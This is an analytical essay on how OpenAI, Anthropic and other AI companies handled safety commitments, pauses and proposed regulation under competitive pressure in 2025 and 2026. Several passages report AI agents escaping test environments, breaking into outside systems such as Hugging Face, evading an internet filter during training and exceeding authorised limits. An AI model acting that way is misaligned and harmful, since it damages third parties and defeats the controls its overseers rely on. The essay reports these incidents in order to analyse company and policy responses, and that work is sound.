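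## What have AI companies done with their safeguards under competition?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written down how a careless competitor would affect their precautions. In 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to lower its safeguards in that situation, and in 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause. But in 2026 both companies also stopped training runs and held back models, sometimes at what looks like real expense.

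### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI rates a model High if it makes a known kind of severe harm significantly more likely, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It rates a model Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, and says it will halt further work until it has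 specified them.

The policy then makes an exception. If a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own in that area, on these conditions:

| OpenAI's condition | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| It must "rigorously confirm" what the competitor has done | Outsiders can test a released model, but rarely an unreleased one |
| The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | OpenAI makes this judgment |
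| It must "publicly acknowledge" the change | Anyone |
| Its safeguards must stay "more protective" than the competitor's, and it must share information to prove it | Outsiders, if the information is detailed enough |

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop 60%. The clause would let OpenAI lower its own rate to just above 60% if it judged that the overall risk would hardly change. Whether the risk would change depends on what the people OpenAI now blocks would do. If they would all switch to the rival's model, OpenAI's stricter filter prevents no harm. If some would give up, or never find out that the other model is laxer, a weaker filter would help them do harm.

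OpenAI says it added the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. If every company adopted the condition, none could set its safeguards below those of the least careful company, but all of them could lower theirs to that level.

OpenAI's public announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions relaxing safeguards only if a competitor releases a high-risk system. The policy itself also covers a competitor that has developed such a system but not released it. An unreleased model can't help criminals unless somebody steals it, so it is a much weaker reason for OpenAI to relax the safeguards on a model it sells.

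Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, assesses whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. The conditions in the table do not apply to that assessment, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases. The group can only make recommendations. OpenAI's top executives may reject them, and a board committee oversees the executives' decisions.

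Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The clause's conditions require OpenAI to do more than match its competitors. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the condition on overall risk, which matters most to the public.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out capability levels and the protections that each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The commitment was never absolute, because Anthropic could revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not accept similar limits.

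On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures, in version 3.0 of its safety policy (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company said the industry had not reached the consensus about risks that Anthropic had hoped for. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

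This is the handicap argument, made by a careful builder about itself. The argument is strongest if the danger comes from the most advanced system, and weaker if every company's systems add to the danger. Dropping the promise may have done some harm even if Anthropic would never have had to keep it, because any rival willing to slow down if others did too had one less reason to expect that they would.

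Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it plans to do itself. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety work and a series of risk reports, and the policy provides for outside reviewers. An appendix contains Anthropic's commitments about competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, kept that appendix.

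Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in the twenty months to May 2025 and five between February and July 2026. A revision can add or remove protections, and outsiders can usually see which because Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most changes. But competitors can't put much trust in a promise that the company may rewrite a few weeks later.

Anthropic also wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's AI safety law. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees this as proof that the company will submit one policy for the law and another "for real" if necessary. He also doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they wanted to.

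Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This commitment depends on what the company's leaders believe, whereas the original depended on a model's capabilities and the protections the company had ready, which an outside expert could in principle examine. Thezvi objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks he would notice if safe development became impossible, or why he would then stop.

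### Pauses after something went wrong

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped the closed environments where their developers were testing them. Some broke into real computer systems while trying to complete a task, as CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

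In August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest reinforcement-learning run was still on hold on 21 August, according to *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026). Sam Altman told Heath that the company was studying "various degrees of misalignment", meaning cases where a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI restarted the run a week later.

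OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it says adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models it monitors. The company-wide increase is smaller because OpenAI does not monitor everything. The 20% figure is close to the increase from Anthropic's first practical classifiers and far above the increase from its later ones. Safeguards that a company sets up in a hurry after an accident may need more computing than ones it has had a year to refine.

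Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own in July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For several weeks it also suspended its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the start of September.

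OpenAI had to stop again that month. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended the run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

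OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Because OpenAI found the problem before any customer had the model, the decision is better evidence of caution than the earlier pauses. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, since businesses would hardly have wanted an agent that exceeded its instructions.

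Such pauses protect the company as well as the public. A model that attacks other firms exposes its owner to lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so even a selfish builder has good reason to stop and repair it. The pauses are weak evidence that companies will give up an advantage for the sake of outsiders. But they do show that a leading company can stop some of its most important work for weeks and stay in business, which counts against any executive's claim that competition makes delay impossible.

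OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down during the same summer, but each had its own incidents to deal with, so the timing doesn't show that either company's restraint encouraged the other's.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought the companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. Predictability matters because a rival can't plan around a pause whose start and end depend on one company's private judgment. Anthropic said in its account of the pauses that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for more coordination on pacing.

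### Models held back without an accident

A company gives up more when it holds back a model that seems to work. In October 2026 Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic's response to a dispute over a leaked AI safety bill. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that the list included how Anthropic handled its Mythos-class models. Anthropic first had these models in February but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them.

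Amodei wrote that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of this. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The partners therefore had about four months with the models before ordinary customers did, and perhaps eight before a Chinese rival came close, which was useful time for repairing flaws.

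Outsiders can confirm the release date but can't easily tell what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic might have needed part of the four months to finish the product or find enough computing power for all its customers. Amodei also said that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biology safeguards as a selling point against it. This supports the claim that constraints can handicap a careful builder, though Amodei was arguing that his company had made sacrifices.

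Google restricted access to its Gemini 4 Argon model when it announced it on 30 September, Business Today reported. A limited launch lets a company find faults while few people are exposed to them. Companies also commonly introduce new products this way, so it doesn't prove that Google gave anything up. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's proposals.

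Meta delayed one of its Muse models, citing safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentioned the delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive announced that the company had postponed work on its next model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described this and several other measures as first steps towards rules he wants Congress to impose on every leading developer.

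| Anthropic's measure | Duration | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing the pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | People with access inside the company |
| Pausing the general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Anyone can see whether a model comes out, but not how well the classifiers work |
| Limiting employees' use of a frontier model | During further tests and work on monitoring | People with access inside the company |
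| Keeping each new frontier model out of research on its successors, except for safety work | 14 days | People with access inside the company |

Some news reports ran the first two measures together. The six weeks apply to pretraining, while the pause in releases has no fixed end.

Keeping a better model from employees can slow a company's research as well as reduce its sales. Freedom Bunker notes that Claude writes over 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems.

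Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and tighter security around the weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal a model. Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one led to the delay. But the decision came only a few months after Anthropic's own models had acted without authorisation, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September. The delay is the clearest case in 2026 of a leading company postponing training before anything had gone wrong with the model being trained, though the events of the summer probably made it easier to justify.

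Anthropic has put people and money into the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Much of this would also benefit Anthropic by protecting its secrets from thieves and competitors.

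Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it.

Anthropic's six-week delay in training its latest model is short compared with the speed of AI development. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much improvement as 92 weeks at the earlier pace. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing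 models while it waits. A company can therefore lose much of its lead through a delay that gives society little extra time to prepare.

Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's pause, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but Heath had suggested in August that a listed company that did what OpenAI had just done should expect a strong market reaction. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was worth about $1.3 trillion by then, down from $2 trillion on its first day of trading, and still had to balance its safety values against Wall Street's expectations. Investors' patience would be tested more if a pause continued while a rival took Anthropic's customers.

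### Did anyone follow, and can anyone check?

Anthropic made its delay public only on 30 November. Google had kept releasing models through much of that month, and OpenAI had slowed down that autumn because of its own safety problems, so neither company was responding to the delay. Nobody can yet tell whether another developer will postpone a training run because Anthropic did.

In September Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees, and OpenAI then made the same commitment. This is some evidence for Amodei's "race to the top", but it is weaker because OpenAI had just had a public accident that gave it its own reasons to accept more scrutiny.

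The commitment may also be weaker than it sounds. Thezvi calls it excellent, but says the companies have not given evaluators everything employees can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. CyberScoop names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the evaluators at Anthropic. Evaluators in that position could establish whether pretraining had really stopped.

Without outside checks, the public has to rely on the company's word. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether anyone could tell if the pause was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader answered that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. That is a reasonable defence against an outright lie, but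 it is less useful against a genuine pause that happens to come at a convenient time.

A chief executive's essay also gives little assurance to a rival that would slow down only if Anthropic did. The rival can more easily observe Anthropic's pause in releases, but can learn little from it about the work inside the company.

### Publicity, protection or caution?

Sceptics have attributed nearly every call to slow down to selfish motives. When, in June 2026, Amodei proposed giving government the power to block dangerous AI, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or using frightening scenarios as a marketing ploy. The timing also invited suspicion, as Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly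 filed for its stock listing only days before it published a report urging the major laboratories to slow down or pause.

The November announcement came too late to raise the price at which Anthropic first sold its shares, though existing shareholders benefited when the price rose that day. It also came less than a month after congressional elections in which many voters turned against AI companies. A firm that hopes to influence new laws has reason to appear responsible at such a time.

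But Amodei openly wants publicity for these measures, because a delay can't set an example if nobody hears of it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practices. Thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. A sincere company and a cynical one would both announce a pause, so the announcement doesn't show which kind of company it is. What the company gave up is better evidence, and four months without general sales of Mythos are more persuasive than an essay.

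Anthropic's statements about regulation support the charge of protectionism better than its actions do. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, argues that rules for the frontier companies would let those companies write the rules and shut others out. The rules that Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier developers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. They would spare small firms, except those trying to catch up. But a company that delays its own model gives competitors time. Delaying would make sense as a way to keep them out only if the company expected it to lead to a law that hindered them more than the delay helped them.

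In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture (bending regulation to serve the industry it is supposed to control). He answered that the company had tried to put caution and prudence before speed and profit. Anthropic still released new models in the months after the essay, including updates to Mythos and Fable.

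Thezvi has a deeper objection that would hold even if every pause were sincere. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies that effect. Thezvi thinks the standard Anthropic wants others to copy is "woefully inadequate", in which case having them copy it would not be worth speeding up the field.

Zuckerberg's view suggests that if a company can delay its own model when it finds a problem, as Meta did, perhaps nobody needs to slow the whole industry. That is a good answer for faults that a company can find in time and would suffer from itself. It does not help when a company sees a danger to other people but fears that a competitor will go ahead regardless. Amodei argues that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

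Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. This gap is what one would expect of a company that would accept a longer delay if its rivals had to accept it too, though critics could call it hypocrisy.

Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic will have to decide in January whether to begin pretraining or extend the delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development that month. The framework would restore some of what Anthropic removed from its scaling policy in February 2026 if it named conditions under which training must stop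 and Anthropic applied them to itself.

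## What would make constraints worth keeping for every builder?

A builder leaves out a worthwhile safeguard because it costs too much, because other people would bear most of the harm, or because rivals that skip it would gain an advantage. Each reason needs a different remedy.

| What the remedy changes | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of the constraint** | Shared safety research, subsidies | Builders may spend the savings on speed |
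| **Builder's share of the harm** | Liability, insurance | A company cannot pay more than it and its insurers have |
| **What rivals may do** | Common rules | Some builders are beyond the law's reach |
| **What builders know about each other** | Outside evaluators, voluntary agreements | Nobody can make a company keep its word |

### Lowering the cost

The first company to develop a safeguard pays for the research, and later ones can copy it. In the earlier hypothetical example, a safeguard cost 20 million dollars and saved its builder 10 million. Suppose that 15 million of the cost was for research and 5 million was for running it. A builder that gets the research free would save more than it spends, so it would add the safeguard out of self-interest. Publishing the research therefore changes the decision of every builder except the one that paid for it. A subsidy of slightly more than 10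 million would persuade that builder too, and the public would avoid 100 million in expected losses.

Companies have a commercial reason to keep some of this research to themselves. A method that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it a better product. Filters against weapons requests are easier to share, because few customers choose a model for its filters.

Governments could also make computing power cheaper, since safety testing and monitoring use a lot of it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models what competing companies would do with it. Each company divides its spending between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which makes the company more competitive. More capable systems may be harder to make safe, and a parameter θ sets how quickly that difficulty grows. The paper calculates the Nash equilibria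 numerically for different values of θ.

Suppose the price of computing halves and every company does twice as much work on both safety and performance. If the more capable systems need 1.5 times as much safety work to be as safe as the old ones, doubling that work makes them safer. If they need three times as much, they will be more dangerous than the old ones despite the extra work.

According to Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, when the companies are identical, cheaper computing raises safety only if an equal increase in spending on safety and performance raises safety relative to performance. Otherwise, making computing more expensive is the safer policy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. If most safety work gets harder in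 the same way, a general subsidy for computing could backfire.

In the model, giving the subsidy only to a careful company is often no improvement, because its rival may take more risks to catch up. If the rival got the money instead, the careful company would not respond so recklessly. Subsidising the careful company is usually better only when its rival believes there is almost no risk of disaster, presumably because such a rival has few precautions left to drop.

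A subsidy large enough to put one company far ahead would make that company as safe as the government liked, because it would no longer have to hurry. A smaller subsidy can do harm, since companies that are slightly behind are the most tempted to trade safety for performance. Helping the leader is generally safer than helping a company that is behind, though this depends on the model's assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, and favour limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

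Jensen doubts that simply changing prices is a promising way to improve safety. He prefers a discount for companies that pass a safety audit, which rewards the precaution itself. The discount's effectiveness depends on the quality of the audit, and a company could still spend the money it saves on moving faster.

### Making the builder pay for the harm

Liability law makes a company compensate people it has harmed. In the invented example, an accident would cost the builder 1 billion dollars and everyone else 10 billion. If the builder had to pay for all of it, lowering the chance of the accident by one percentage point would save it an expected 110 million. It would then spend 20 million on the safeguard, and no official would have to tell it which one to use.

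But a company still can't lose more than it has, so only one with more than 2 billion dollars to lose would add the safeguard. The leading AI companies are worth far more than that, so liability could work well on them for accidents of this size.

Liability works much less well for catastrophes. Suppose an accident would cost the public 13 trillion dollars, ten times what Anthropic was worth at the end of November 2026. A safeguard that lowers the accident's probability by one in 10,000 is worth 1.3 billion dollars to the public but at most 130 million to the company, because the company can't lose more than it is worth. No court would be left to award damages after a disaster that killed nearly everyone.

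In most cases the victim must also show that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. One careful builder can raise that standard for the others. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two American tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held the owners of these tugs liable, because a radio was cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

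The same argument could apply to a classifier that adds 1% to computing costs. Once one AI company has shown that the classifier works, a victim's lawyers can argue that rival companies were negligent not to use one. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented companies from arguing in court that they are not responsible because their AI acted autonomously.

Insurance can make a builder pay now for the risk of a loss years away. If a builder had 10 billion dollars of cover, a safeguard that lowered the chance of a claim for the full amount by one percentage point would reduce the insurer's expected payments by 100 million dollars. An insurer that could verify the safeguard could therefore offer a much lower premium. If it couldn't, the builder would pay the same premium with or without the safeguard, and would have less reason to be careful than if it had no insurance.

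Insurers normally set prices from records of past claims, which don't exist for AI catastrophes, and their funds are limited. The American nuclear industry faces the same problem, so the law requires each reactor operator to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared pool if the damage from another operator's accident exceeds that operator's cover. Together, the insurance and the pool provide roughly $16 billion, and Congress has to decide who pays for any damage beyond that. A similar pool for AI would give each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safeguards, but it would cover only a tiny part of a $13 trillion loss.

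### What existing laws require

A common rule can prevent harm before anyone has to pay for it, and it stops careless builders from gaining an advantage by skipping the safeguard. Europe and several American states already have such rules. These are the main ones for AI builders:

| Law | Starts | What builders must do | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act**, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
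| **EU AI Act**, high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Manage risks, allow human oversight, meet standards for accuracy and security | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
| **California SB 53** | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
| **California SB 243**, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, protect children from sexual content | Users who suffer harm can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
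| **New York RAISE Act** | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The EU AI Act and California's SB 243 apply most directly to built-in constraints. To reduce the risk that its model helps with weapons, a company has to change the model, add safeguards around it or withhold it, not just publish a document about the risk. Companies can usually choose the method, so an effective filter would be enough. The National Law Review reports that the EU's later amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. A company that builds an image generator can hardly comply unless its product refuses some requests.

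SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes both as transparency legislation, along with Illinois SB 315, which Anthropic also supported in 2026. But SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once it is in that document. Because the company decides what to promise, the law also gives it a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California, so it can change its other safety policy without breaking this law.

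None of these laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model, though, which could slow that company down. The amendments postponed the high-risk rules from their original start date in August 2026.

The penalties also differ in size. The builder in the example loses a net 10 million dollars by adding its safeguard, so a single 1-million-dollar fine would not justify adding it. For a company with worldwide sales of 50 billion euros, the EU's 3% fine would be 1.5 billion euros. Even a 1% chance of that fine has an expected cost of 15 million euros, which is enough to make the safeguard worthwhile.

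### Building trust without a law

If builders are in a stag hunt, they may need information about each other more than they need punishment. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield proposed four ways for AI companies to make cooperation more likely. Companies can correct false beliefs about the industry, such as exaggerated claims that a race is under way. They can also work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward high safety standards.

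Joint research supports cooperation by giving companies a shared benefit and some experience of one another's reliability. Oversight makes it easier to tell whether a rival is keeping its promises. Rewards reduce what a careful company loses when a rival is careless, so misjudging that rival does less damage.

The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit are the most developed version of this oversight. These embedded evaluators work alongside a company's staff, much as bank supervisors do. They can find out about a secret training run, the kind of cheating that makes pacing hard to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. To reassure rivals, they need only confirm that a company has stopped training, without revealing how its models work. But they must also be free to publish bad news, or their silence will be hard to interpret.

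On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. An auditor might find that a company had broken its commitments, but the accord provides no way to punish the company.

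The accord could still help companies that would behave well if they trusted each other, but it does little about a company that would gain by cheating even if everyone else was careful.

### May competitors agree to slow down?

Companies that go further could break competition law. American and European law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce or develop, because such agreements usually hurt customers.

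Good intentions do not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society's ethical rules prohibited engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful should take the argument to Congress. AI companies that agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous would make a very similar argument.

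Two European Commission decisions show how much the content of an agreement matters. In 1999 the Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop producing their least energy-efficient models, which raised a standard for everyone's benefit. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of 875 million euros because they and Daimler had held back technical progress by agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required.

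An agreement that every chatbot must refuse to help with nerve agents resembles the washing-machine case. An agreement to postpone more capable models has a far better purpose than the carmakers' agreement, but it is harder to defend than the first because it restricts technical development. A company may slow down on its own, but if it publicly offers to slow down provided its rivals do too, a competition authority might treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

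Companies can cooperate more safely by publishing safety findings and letting evaluators check each company's work separately. American law also protects competitors that jointly ask the government for a rule. If Congress required every company to wait, none of them would need a private agreement. A company that cannot legally arrange a joint pause therefore has another good reason to ask for a common rule, which weakens the argument that such requests prove bad faith.

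### What Amodei wants Congress to do

Anthropic has asked for increasingly strict rules. In 2025 it supported laws that made companies disclose their tests and safety procedures. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei explained that earlier rules might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers, because nobody knew what form they would take. He now thought the risks were clear enough to require testing. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, as with aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework also called for investment in society's defences, including against biological threats.

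The proposals Amodei published on 30 November go further, because they cover training and internal use as well as release. He lists five principles for a federal law:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** A government agency or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology and cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
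- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop later ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- **Pacing.** Authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety.

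The speed limit is meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it shapes the next one. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime, so a 90-day wait would probably delay progress by less than 90 days.

For the last principle, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies may use to make AI more capable. He prefers safety thresholds because they give companies a direct incentive to make their models safer, while a computing limit only slows them down, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026).

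The race models suggest that this is an important advantage. In Armstrong's model, every precaution slows a team down, whereas under a safety threshold, a company that has reached the limit can move ahead only by improving its safety. But someone has to measure safety well enough to set the threshold, and Amodei proposes no values for it. If the tests are poor, companies will learn to pass them without becoming much safer. A limit on computing power rewards safety less but is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips.

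Amodei's law would set a minimum that individual states could exceed, and it would leave existing liability in place. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that a company that followed all the new rules would still have to pay for harm caused by its negligence. Regulators always miss something, and if compliance protected a company from lawsuits, the company would have no financial reason to fix what they missed.

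### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were good enough each time its models were about to pass a set capability level. The industry could raise the limits as safety methods improved.

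OpenAI wants the first test to be whether people can monitor what a model does, and wants shared standards so that a company that takes more precautions does not fall behind. InfoCom reports that OpenAI cites as an example its own pause in training, in which it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards. Builder A faced the same assurance problem in the stag hunt.

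The company would base its limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one third, the perplexity falls to 3. Lower perplexity therefore means better prediction, and usually a more capable model.

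Perplexity doesn't require choosing a set of exam questions, but it is a weak basis for a legal limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same score can therefore have very different abilities. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. The company suggests using other tests as well.

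Under both proposals, companies with better safeguards would be allowed to build more capable AI. The proposals differ most over enforcement. Amodei wants a government agency to be able to stop a company, while OpenAI does not explain what would happen to one that exceeded the limits. Until it does, its plan has the same weakness as the White House accord.

Some critics think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that federal legislation has largely stalled but that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. They could pass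 a bill, but President Trump might still resist it.

### Would the law protect the companies that asked for it?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The economic logic behind his charge is sound, because a large company can gain from a burdensome rule if its smaller rivals suffer more. If complying with a rule costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of sales for a company with $50 billion in annual sales, but half of sales for one with $100 million.

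Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, adds that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It exaggerates in saying Anthropic would control them all, since Amodei's plan allows government agencies to do the testing. But AI safety is a small field where many people know each other, and an evaluator who hopes for work or funding from a company may judge that company leniently. Congress could deal with this by paying evaluators from a general levy on the industry and barring them from other business with the companies they examine.

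The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he thinks real capture happens slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are wary of the industry. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked. After criticism, an Anthropic lobbyist promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The episode supports both men's views, because Anthropic had been working on the bill out of public view and promised changes because of the publicity.

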